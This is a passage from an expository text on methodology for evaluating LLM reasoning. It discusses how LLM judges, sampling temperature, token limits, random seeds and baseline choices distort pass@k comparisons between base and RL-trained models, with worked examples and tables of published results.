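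Wen and colleagues had tested their judge differently, by reading solutions to problems on which a model had a few right answers but the judge had approved none. They agreed with the judge's objections. In one published example, the solver treats a product of two logarithms as a sum. These checks make it less likely that the judge was rejecting good solutions by the base model. But they covered rejected solutions, so they give little evidence of how many flawed solutions the judge approved, which Taşaltı and colleagues measured. Wen and colleagues describe the judge as "not infallible" and ask for better ones.

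For the published version of their paper, Wen and colleagues repeated the check with two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The RL-trained model still outperformed the base model on both AIME exams, and the new verdicts on AIME 2025 mostly correlated with the original ones at around 0.7. Taşaltı and colleagues object that two judges that both follow the final answer will agree whether or not the reasoning is sound. This objection is weaker here because Wen and colleagues calculated the correlations only on solutions with the correct answer, so the agreement must have come from something else, though not necessarily from the soundness of the argument.

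On Problem 9 of the first AIME 2025 paper, the base model gave the right answer in 160 of 1,024 samples and the trained model in 154. The larger gpt-oss judge approved none of the base model's solutions and 136 of the trained model's. Checking only the final answers could not have produced this difference, because the two models were right about equally often.

For other problems, the result depends on very few approvals. On Problem 5 of the first AIME 2024 paper, the trained model gave 483 right answers and the judge approved one of them, which was enough to count the problem as solved. The base model gave four right answers, and the judge approved none. If a judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions, it has a 99% chance of approving at least one of 483 flawed solutions, but only a 4% chance of approving at least one of four. At large k, occasional false approvals therefore favor the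 model that gives more right answers.

The trained model's lead on AIME 2025 does not depend on cases like this. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the trained model had at least one approved solution on 23 problems and the base model on 9. On seven of those 23, the trained model had five or fewer approved solutions. If all seven were mistakes, it would still lead by 16 to 9, and it had more than a hundred approved solutions on each of the 16. For this pair of models, the evidence that training helped is therefore stronger than the weakness of the original judge would suggest. It would be stronger still if someone had tested gpt-oss-120b with altered solutions. Sun and colleagues tested its smaller relative, gpt-oss-20b, and found that it changed its verdict on 70% of the flawed solutions it had approved when the final answer was changed to a wrong one.

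### Two checks for a judged metric

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks before anyone uses a metric of this kind as evidence about reasoning. One is that whoever proposes a judge should publish how it responds to deliberate errors. They would give the judge several hundred solutions with damaged reasoning and correct answers, then compare its approval of these with its approval of the clean versions. If approval doesn't change, the score cannot separate sound reasoning from damaged reasoning. The test takes fairly little compute. Their own version, with three judges, used about a sixth of the output that Qwen3.6 needed to judge the ten solvers.

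Evaluators should also report the judged score next to the standard one for every solver and benchmark, because only the difference between them comes from the judge. Taşaltı and colleagues ask for both scores at more than one token limit, and with the solver's extended reasoning on and off, because these settings can change the scores far more than the judge does.

The test should include other errors besides slightly altered numbers. Sun and colleagues found that a judge can catch most circular arguments and still overlook missing steps, so results should be reported separately for each kind of flaw. Human-graded solutions are also useful because they contain mistakes that solvers really make. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, comparing human labels with the verdicts of five judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of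 faulty step. The overall F1 score was 0.93, although the judges still missed some subtle errors.

Even with a judge this good, evaluators should recheck problems on which only a few samples passed. On AIME 2025, the trained model had five or fewer approved solutions on each of seven problems, so evaluators would have had 22 solutions to read.

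## How temperature changes which problems count as solvable

Yue et al. and Zhang et al. compared base models with RL-trained ones at a single temperature, 0.6. A model may solve different hard problems at another temperature, so a pass@k score at one temperature can miss problems the model can solve. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) measured this effect in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* by sampling the same models at 13 temperatures.

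### How temperature reshapes a solution

As described earlier, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). The softmax formula gives the exact probability of token i:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), with the sum over all candidates j.

At T = 0 the formula is undefined, and the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have scores of 3, 2 and 0. The last column of the table gives the probability of a solution that needs C at one step and A at ten others, with these scores at every step.

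| Temperature | A | B | C | C once and A ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 0.6 | 83.6% | 15.8% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| 0.8 | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 0.12% |
| 1.2 | 65.9% | 28.7% | 5.4% | 0.08% |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 makes C almost ten times as likely, but it also makes the model more likely to go wrong at one of the other ten steps. The solution is therefore most likely at a temperature in between. In 1,024 samples, it would have a 71% chance of appearing at least once at T = 0.8, a 58% chance at T = 1.2 and almost no chance at T = 0.2. A solution that needs only A is most likely at T = 0.

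### Pooling the samples from 13 temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, drawing one sample per problem at 0, where the output does not vary, and 1,024 at each higher temperature. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the hardest level of MATH-500 (134 problems), LiveCodeBench and Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what the characters in a story believe.

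Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but pass@1,024 varied. The two scores give very different weight to rare successes. If a model goes from no correct samples to two out of 1,024 on one AIME problem, its average accuracy on the exam rises by less than 0.01 points, while its pass@1,024 rises by 3.3 points.

Wu and colleagues then pooled the samples from all temperatures and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. The pooled score was on average 7.3 points higher than pass@1,024 at T = 0.6 across the four models and five benchmarks. The table shows the mathematics results, with the score at T = 0.6 first and the pooled score second.

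| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0% / 36.7% | 23.3% / 30.0% | 88.1% / 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7% / 50.0% | 43.3% / 50.0% | 92.5% / 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% / 73.3% | 66.7% / 76.7% | 95.5% / 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% / 66.7% | 73.3% / 80.0% | 97.0% / 97.8% |

They explain the gain by saying that the model solves easy problems at every temperature but some hard problems only at certain temperatures. Their example is an AIME 2025 problem on counting the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 samples, both times by reducing it to sin(5x) = k/7 for whole numbers k. At T = 0.9, none of the samples took this approach. The example is weak evidence because, even if temperature made no difference, two successes in 2,048 samples would both fall at the same temperature half the time.

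### The control for the number of samples

The pooled score uses 12,289 samples per problem and the score at T = 0.6 uses 1,024, so some of the gain could come from the extra samples alone. Suppose temperature has no effect, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of four hard problems in 1,024 samples. At any one temperature, it will solve two of the four on average, and often a different two each time. Across 12 temperatures, it will almost certainly solve all four at least once. On a 30-problem exam, that is a gain of 6.7 points, and different temperatures would appear to solve different problems.

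Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at a single temperature, 0.7. The model reached the right answer on some problems it had failed in 1,024 samples. This was expected, because random guessing would almost certainly hit every answer on the exam in 13,312 tries. GPT-5, used as a judge, then checked the reasoning and rejected all the new solutions, which Wu and colleagues regard as guesses. After this check, the extra samples added nothing, but pooling samples from different temperatures still added 6.7 points.

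That gain is two problems, half of the 13.3-point gain in the main comparison. The other half comes from the choice of baseline, since the model solved 18 problems at T = 0.6 and 20 at T = 0.7. The control covers only one model and one exam. If each of the two extra problems had a single approved solution in the pool, a model that solved them at that same rate at every temperature would still miss both in the control about one time in nine.

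The result also depends on the judge, GPT-5, which had to decide whether the model's reasoning was valid. It was given human-written reference solutions and the information that the final answer was right. GPT-5 missed about half the flaws in the tests by Sun and colleagues, although the reference solutions should help here. A judge that misses flaws would normally accept some guesses, so its rejection of every new solution suggests that they were plainly bad. It may also have rejected some that were sound but unusual, and Wu and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. For the pooled score, the greater risk is that the judge accepted a guess, because the more varied answers at higher temperatures include more that are right by luck.

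GPT-5 checked only solutions to AIME problems with at most 32 correct samples out of 1,024. Problems with more correct samples went unchecked, although frequent right answers can also come from bad reasoning. For one problem, a judge used by Wen and colleagues approved only one of 483 right answers. Problems that a model answers correctly this often probably count as solved at most temperatures, so leaving them unchecked is more likely to inflate all the scores than to inflate the gain from pooling.

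### Comparing temperatures at equal cost

A fairer test gives each strategy the same total number of samples. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (*One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, 2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of at least 16 temperatures. On MATH-500 with k = 1,024, the best single temperature scored between 0.2% lower and 1.8% higher, in relative terms, than an even spread over all temperatures. An optimised mix of temperatures, scored on problems left out of the optimisation, did no better than the best single temperature.

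One study found that different problems suit different temperatures. For each problem, it recorded the range of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its maximum. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, the temperature that fell within this range most often did so for between a third and two-thirds of the problems, depending on the model.

Mixing temperatures gains little, because it leaves fewer samples for each one. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures. A model solves each problem 0.2% of the time at its best temperature, never at the other problem's best temperature, and 0.12% of the time at a temperature in between. If 1,000 samples per problem are split equally between the two best temperatures, each problem gets 500 useful samples and has a 63% chance of being solved. With all 1,000 at the intermediate temperature, the chance is 70%. Splitting is better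 only if the success rate at the intermediate temperature is less than about half the best rate.

This does not rule out the two extra problems that Wu and colleagues found. Orly and colleagues did not test AIME, and they excluded problems that a model never solved more than 0.1% of the time at any temperature. With 12,000 samples, such problems could determine the score. Their even spread also included temperatures as high as 2.0, where models solve much less. But for k up to about a thousand, their results suggest that evaluators can get most of the benefit of pooling from one well-chosen temperature.

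### Why the best temperature rises with k

The best temperature depends on k. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that a Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed this to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures. Orly and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models on MATH-500, although it was slight for Qwen3-8B.

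| Model | Best at k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Temperature can greatly affect how many problems a model solves at large k. On LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B solved 18.6% of the problems with one sample at T = 0.3 and 14.3% at T = 1.0. With 512 samples, it solved 66.0% at T = 0.3 and 89.1% at T = 1.0. An evaluator who tuned the temperature for pass@1 and then reported pass@512 would have understated the share of problems the model could solve by 23 percentage points.

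For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This always increases with p, so the temperature with the highest success rate is best at every k. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) includes this observation, and Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, builds on it. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because easy and hard problems respond differently to temperature, so variety alone does not explain the pattern.

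In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy and half are hard. As the temperature goes from 0 to 1, the success rate falls steadily from 60% to 30% on the easy problems and rises from 25% to 40% on the hard ones. With one sample, the average score is 42.5% at T = 0 and 35% at T = 1. With ten samples, the average score is 97.2% at T = 0 and 98.3% at T = 1, because the model solves almost all the easy problems at either temperature and the hard ones affect the score more. The best temperature is 0 for k = 1, 0.32 for k = 3 and 0.67 for k = 10, and it approaches 0.78 as k grows.

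The best temperature can also fall as k grows. Jeong gives a second example in which raising the temperature lowers the success rate from 70% to 10% on a fifth of the problems and raises it from 20% to 80% on the rest. With one sample, T = 1 is best because it helps the larger group. At large k, the few problems that T = 1 makes hard limit the score, and the best temperature drops towards 0.42. An evaluator therefore has to measure the best temperature for each k instead of assuming that a higher one will help.

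### An RL-trained model and its starting model

Wu and colleagues also applied pooling to the dispute over reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, an RL-trained version of it, on AIME 2025. Both models reasoned at length before answering, so Qwen3-4B was not strictly a base model. They ran Polaris at its developers' suggested temperature of 1.4, with 128 samples per problem.

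With samples from one temperature, the starting model narrowed the gap with Polaris as k grew but never closed it. When Wu and colleagues pooled the starting model's samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, each model solved 27 of the 30 problems. Both failed on problems 14 and 15. Polaris also failed on problem 13, and the starting model on problem 28.

The comparison favours the starting model, because Polaris had samples from only one temperature. If the temperatures were again 0.1 apart, the starting model had about 14 times as many samples per problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing all 128, so Polaris might well have solved problem 13 with more attempts. The result does not establish that the two models have the same range.

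The effect of temperature weakens any claim based on a single setting. If a trained model solves more problems than its starting model at one temperature, that does not prove that training taught it to solve new problems, since the starting model may solve them at another temperature. Likewise, when a base model overtakes a trained one at T = 0.6, as Yue and colleagues found, the trained model may be able to solve more problems at a higher temperature.

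### A common temperature or each model's best

The same temperature can affect models differently, so using one temperature for every model can make a comparison unfair. Suppose training doubles the gaps between a model's token scores. By the softmax formula, the trained model at T = 1.2 then has the same token probabilities as the starting model at T = 0.6. If an evaluator runs both at 0.6, the trained model produces much more repetitive samples, which puts it at a disadvantage at large k.

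The alternative is to run each model at its own best temperature. This is closer to what a user who tunes the settings would get, but it biases the score upward if the evaluator chooses the temperature on the test problems themselves. In the earlier example of four hard problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved at any temperature, the model solves two on average. At the best of 12 temperatures, it solves 3.5 on average. On a 30-problem exam, choosing the best temperature afterwards therefore adds about five percentage points to the score, even though temperature has no effect.

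The bias grows with the number of temperatures tried, and that number may differ between models. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, they reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and from two for GPT-J, all measured on the test problems.

Average accuracy leaves less room for this bias because it varies less. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a further-trained Qwen3-8B on 120 competition problems with 12 samples each. Its accuracy was 64.4% at T = 0.6, 64.3% at 0.8, 66.0% at 1.0 and 65.4% at 1.2. They used T = 1.0 for their main results, which was also the best of the four on these problems. Even if they chose it for that reason, it scored only 1.7 points higher than the worst temperature.

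Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing the temperature on other problems. Orly and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench by leaving out one problem at a time, choosing the temperature on the rest and scoring the omitted one. For GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B, the scores were at most one point lower than when they chose the temperature on all the problems. But they had 766 and 359 problems, respectively, and the bias can be much larger on an exam with 30.

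The problems used to choose a temperature do not need to match the test closely in difficulty. At a given k, temperature matters mainly for problems with success rates around 1/k, because the model solves much easier ones and fails on much harder ones at almost any reasonable temperature. Orly and colleagues checked this by randomly changing the weights of easy and hard problems before choosing a temperature. Even with severe distortions, about 90% of the choices lowered the score on the original mix by less than 10%. Tuning at the k that the evaluator will report is more important.

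### Reasoning models with a fixed temperature

Some commercial models do not let the evaluator choose the temperature. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted the error they received after requesting a temperature of 0.1. The model accepted only the default value of 1. Later versions such as GPT-5.4 accept other temperatures only when reasoning is turned off.

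Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) averaged scores over five runs on *GIM*, Meta's benchmark of 820 problems, and left the temperature unset because, they write, reasoning models "universally lock it". This is too strong. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose any temperature, and *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests at four temperatures from 0 to 1, including runs with extended reasoning on. With all its runs combined, the number of correct answers out of 156 at each temperature ranged only from 46 at T = 1 to 50 at T = 0.4 and 0.7.

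To compare an open model with a commercial one whose temperature is fixed at 1.0, an evaluator can either run both at 1.0 or tune the open model's temperature, which gives it an advantage the commercial model cannot have. At k = 1,024, a temperature of 1.0 was at or near the best value for three of the four models that Orly and colleagues tested on MATH-500, so the fixed setting may lower scores only slightly at large k. Outside evaluators cannot measure this effect on a model whose provider fixes the temperature.

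## How token limits and random variation distort comparisons

Developers choose the temperature and other settings when they test a model, and these choices can affect its score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested more than thirty small reasoning models under common conditions and found that many published gains shrank or disappeared. The models date from early 2025 and have 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so their scores are out of date, but the same errors can affect any comparison.

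They began by collecting the settings behind published scores on AIME 2024. The table gives six examples.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
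| Oat-Zero | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

Oat-Zero and LIMR come from Qwen2.5-Math models, which write fairly short solutions, so a limit of about 3,000 tokens may lower their scores only slightly. The same limit would greatly lower the score of an R1-Distill model, whose solutions can run past 10,000 tokens.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved pass@1 by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Lower token limits reduced accuracy. With identical settings, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's AIME score at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. They used only three runs per program, so chance could explain that drop.

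### How far a score moves by chance

A sampling program picks tokens with a random-number generator, so changing the generator's starting number, called the seed, gives new solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points on AIME 2024 and AMC23. These exams are short, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 points on AMC23, which has 40.

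The paper calls the 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average. That cannot be right for most models, because the largest standard deviation in its main results is 9.0 points and most of those on AIME are between 3 and 6. The figure fits the gap between the best and worst runs much better. Over 20 runs, this gap is usually about 3.7 standard deviations, or about 15 points if the standard deviation is 4.

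The size of the variation follows from the solver's success rates. If the solver solves problem i with probability p_i, and the exam has M problems, the standard deviation of a single run is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / M.

Problems that a solver always or never solves add no random variation to its score. Suppose a solver always solves ten of 30 problems, never solves another ten and solves each of the remaining ten half the time. Its average score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √2.5 / 30, or 5.3 points, for a single run. Averaging over ten runs reduces this to 1.7 points, and over 64 runs to 0.7. An evaluator needs about 56 runs of each of two such solvers to detect a two-point difference between them with reasonable confidence.

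*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treated the average of 64 samples per problem as the true score for each of four R1-Distill models. Averages of 32 samples were generally within about a point of that score. The paper also found that scores changed by up to 3.9 points between public copies of the AIME problems that describe the diagrams differently.

Their fixed-seed experiment matters even more for pass@k. When they reused one seed for every sample, the smallest model's score stopped changing after one sample in 37 of 48 trials and after two in the other 11, apparently because later samples repeated earlier ones. An evaluator who fixes the seed this way to make a test reproducible could therefore report a pass@64 that is really a pass@1 or pass@2.

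Even with proper sampling, chance still affects pass@k, but through harder problems. Suppose the solver in the example has a 1% chance per attempt on each of five of its ten "impossible" problems. In 64 attempts, it has a 47% chance of solving each one at least once. If the evaluator draws exactly 64 samples per problem, these five problems alone give the score a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

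If the 30 problems are randomly selected from a large collection, the same solver's average on them estimates its average on the whole collection with a standard error of 7.5 points, and drawing more samples per problem does not reduce this error. Comparing two solvers on the same problems removes part of it, because an unusually easy exam raises both scores.

### Which gains survived

In their main re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with its best sampling settings, using ten seeds on AIME and AMC23 and three on the other benchmarks. The token limit was 32,768, except for models based on Qwen2.5-Math, which had a limit of 4,096. Each trained model therefore had the same limit as its starting model, but Qwen2.5-Math models had a much lower limit than R1-Distill models.

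Later that year, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They averaged scores over 32 samples per problem and used the same grader and similar prompts for every model. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models trained by reinforcement learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill.

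| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The starting model scored 28.7% in the test by Hochlehnert and colleagues and 31.2% in the one by Zhu and colleagues, so Open-RS3 had little or no lead over it. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain Open-RS3's published score, which is about 3.5 standard deviations above its re-tested average. Even the best of 20 runs would usually reach only about 39%. Other differences in the set-up, or the choice of which version of the model to publish, must have contributed.

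DeepScaleR kept a clear lead in both re-tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues judged it the only robust improvement among the RL-trained versions of R1-Distill. They found no significant gain for STILL-3, although in their own figures it beat the starting model by 6.0 points (2.6 standard errors) on AIME 2024 and by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. These results are some evidence that STILL-3 improved on one exam, but weak evidence that it improved at mathematics in general.

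Some models scored higher in the re-test by Tu and colleagues than in their published results. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 50.0%, and an Nvidia model scored 85.7% on AMC23, compared with a published 79.3%.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero's training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, far more than chance could explain. The model's score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect the methods had overfitted to the older exam. Qwen's own instruction-tuned models usually matched or beat the RL-trained ones. The main exception was Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which outscored its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six benchmarks.

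They also checked whether training lowered pass@k while raising pass@1. The table shows each model's change, in points, from its starting model. S1.1-7B was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, while the other two were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model and exam | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
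| DeepScaleR, AMC23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| S1.1-7B, AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that training does not consistently reduce the variety of solutions. They also wrote that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too, but two rows of the table contradict that. DeepScaleR's advantage also shrank on all three exams as k grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The numbers are noisy, since the same DeepScaleR gain on AIME 2025 is 4.4 points in this table and 8.0 in the main re-test. Ten samples are also too few to test a claim about what happens after tens or hundreds of samples.

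### Why a common limit penalises the longer writer

A token limit that suits one model can be far too short for another, whose unfinished samples then count as wrong. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, this often happens when an evaluator copies a limit from a test of models that answer directly and applies it to models that reason at length first.

The token limit can make two equally able solvers score differently. Suppose solvers A and B each solve any of 30 problems in half of their samples if they have enough tokens to finish. A needs 5,000 tokens on 18 of the problems and 10,000 on the other 12, and B needs twice as many on each.

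| Token limit | A, pass@1 | A, pass@64 | B, pass@1 | B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With a 16,000-token limit, B cannot finish any sample on the 12 longer problems, so no number of attempts will raise its score above 60%. If the limit instead cut off a random 40% of B's samples on every problem, B's pass@1 would still be 30%, but its pass@64 would be almost 100%. Cut-offs that fall on the same problems affect pass@k like the clustered false rejections described earlier.

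Real models show the same pattern. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives AIME scores for several models at limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Average tokens used (32K limit) | Score, 16K limit | Score, 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8,332 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 16,183 | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM-Air-106B | 20,859 | 40.0% | 83.3% |
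| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 25,812 | 10.0% | 56.7% |

At the lower token limit, the models rank exactly in order of brevity, with the briefest first. Qwen3-Next leads GLM-Air by 17 points at that limit, but the two are level at the higher one. Qwen-3.6-Plus used so many tokens on average that the higher limit probably cut off many of its solutions too.

Rankings also change at much smaller limits. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the order of the models reversed on all three. Token limits can also distort comparisons between two modes of the same model. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 87.5% of the GSM8K problems within 256 tokens when it answered directly, but 18.0% when it reasoned at length first. The limit cut off 98.6% of the long-reasoning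 solutions, and the few that finished were all correct. Long reasoning caught up with direct answering at 2,048 tokens.

Grading only the samples that finish within the token limit usually makes the score too high, because solvers tend to finish on the easier problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer solutions were more often wrong even when they ended well short of the limit. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which one condition scored 63.6% overall and 82.9% on complete answers. The limit cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included extra context but 38.6% when it did not, so neither score allowed a fair comparison, and the researchers discarded the pilot.

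A better remedy is to record how many samples reach the token limit and raise it until few do. In an example with short answers from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 3.0% of outputs reached a 512-token limit and accuracy was 92.0%. Doubling the limit cut the share of outputs reaching it to 0.2% and raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. If almost no outputs reach the limit and the score is still surprisingly low, the cause is something else, such as the prompt or the answer extraction.

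### Raising the limit on AIME 2026

In their September 2026 audit of CoT-Pass@k, Taşaltı and colleagues measured how much the token limit can change pass@64. They ran Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B with long reasoning on the English AIME 2026 problems, first with a limit of 16,384 tokens and then with 65,536.

| | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Samples cut off | 84–90% | 9–18% |
| Pass@1, 4B model | 10.5% | 75.4% |
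| Pass@1, 9B model | 16.2% | 84.5% |
| Pass@64, both models | 40.0% | 96.7% |

At the lower token limit, the 4B model finished 10.4% of its samples and got 10.5% right, while the 9B model finished 16.1% and got 16.2% right. Nearly every finished sample must have been correct, so pass@1 measured little more than how often each model finished. Grading only the finished samples would have given both models nearly 100%, well above their scores with a higher limit.

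The cut-offs were clearly concentrated on particular problems. If the 4B model had solved every problem in 10.5% of its samples, its pass@64 would have been 99.9%. Instead, it solved 12 of the 30 problems at the lower limit and 29 at the higher one. Solutions were shorter on the Turkish and Portuguese translations and the Turkish olympiad, where doubling the limit to 32,768 tokens raised pass@64 by 3 to 17 points.

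CoT-Pass@64 equalled pass@64 exactly on all four benchmarks at both token limits, because the judge approved at least one correct sample for every problem with a right answer. The gap between the two scores therefore stayed at zero while pass@64 more than doubled, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap would have missed the increase.

Taşaltı and colleagues also kept the limit at 16,384 tokens and turned long reasoning on and off. The table gives averages for the two models on the English and Turkish versions of the same 30 problems.

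| Long reasoning | Language | Samples cut off | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | English | 27.9% | 55.8% | 91.7% |
| Off | Turkish | 16.6% | 35.7% | 88.3% |
| On | English | 86.7% | 13.4% | 40.0% |
| On | Turkish | 39.9% | 57.2% | 85.0% |

The models scored higher in English with long reasoning off, but much higher in Turkish with it on. The English lead at pass@64 had been only one problem for each model, but the lead at pass@1 went from 20 points to a deficit of 44. The language of the reasoning does not obviously explain this, since the models mostly reasoned in English, or in a mixture of languages, on the Turkish version too. The main difference is that they ran out of tokens far more often in English, so a reader who saw only the results with long reasoning on might wrongly conclude that they do mathematics better in Turkish.

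### When the judge runs out of tokens

A judge model that reasons before it decides can also reach its token limit and may then return no verdict. In the audit's majority vote over three readings, a reading without a verdict counted as neither an approval nor a rejection. If all three readings ended this way, the solution failed even though the judge had never rejected it.

The Gemma 4 judge, which also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, reached it on 33% to 54% of its readings of solutions by the two Qwen3.5 models with long reasoning, compared with 2% to 14% for solutions by two smaller Gemma 4 models. The rate for the other judge, Qwen3.6, never exceeded 18%, and it had usually written its verdict before it was cut off.

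Suppose a judge reads each correct solution three times and approves it whenever it finishes, but runs out of tokens on half its readings of one solver's work and a tenth of its readings of another's. If the cut-offs are independent and one approval is enough, the first solver loses 12.5% of its correct solutions and the second loses 0.1%. If the rule requires three approvals, the losses rise to 87.5% and 27.1%. However, the judge will probably run out of tokens every time it reads a long or difficult solution. If this happens with the same half of the first solver's correct solutions, that solver loses half of them under either rule.

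With long reasoning on, the Gemma judge lowered pass@64 by an average of 5.7 points on the four competition benchmarks, compared with 1.4 points for Qwen3.6 on the same solutions. Taşaltı and colleagues then counted every judgment cut off by the token limit as an approval, which removed 92.7% of Gemma's drop and left about 0.4 points. The 92.7% is an upper bound on the limit's effect, because Gemma would have rejected some of those solutions if it had finished.

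At k = 64, scores under the Gemma judge fell by an average of 5.3 points for the Qwen solvers and 6.1 points for the Gemma solvers, so the difference in cut-off rates did not leave the Qwen solvers with a larger drop. At that k, a solver with many correct samples can lose most of its approvals and still have the problem counted as solved. At k = 1, every lost approval lowers the score, and the same cut-offs would lower the Qwen solvers' scores more.

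Token limits do not explain why judges lowered the scores of the older Qwen2.5 solvers so much. When the same recount treated every cut-off reading as an approval, at least 15.2 points of the average 19.7-point gap remained under Qwen3.6, and at least 18.6 of 20.1 points remained under the original judge.

Evaluators can miss that a judge ran out of tokens if they check only whether a program found a verdict. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, a judge reached its token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the program still extracted a result from them. Missing verdicts are easier to notice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two judges with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One gave no readable verdict about 24% of the time, while the other almost always gave one. Requiring an explanation and then a verdict in a fixed structure removed these failures. The judges in that study compared pairs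 of responses, and their explanations normally took a few hundred tokens. A judge that needs 20,000 tokens to check a long proof would still need a higher limit.

### Weak baselines in studies of reinforcement learning

Understating the starting model's score makes training look more effective than it is. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the one in Qwen's official reports or in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu also worked on. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Their suggested fixes include better answer extraction, the recommended temperature and the same token limit for both models.

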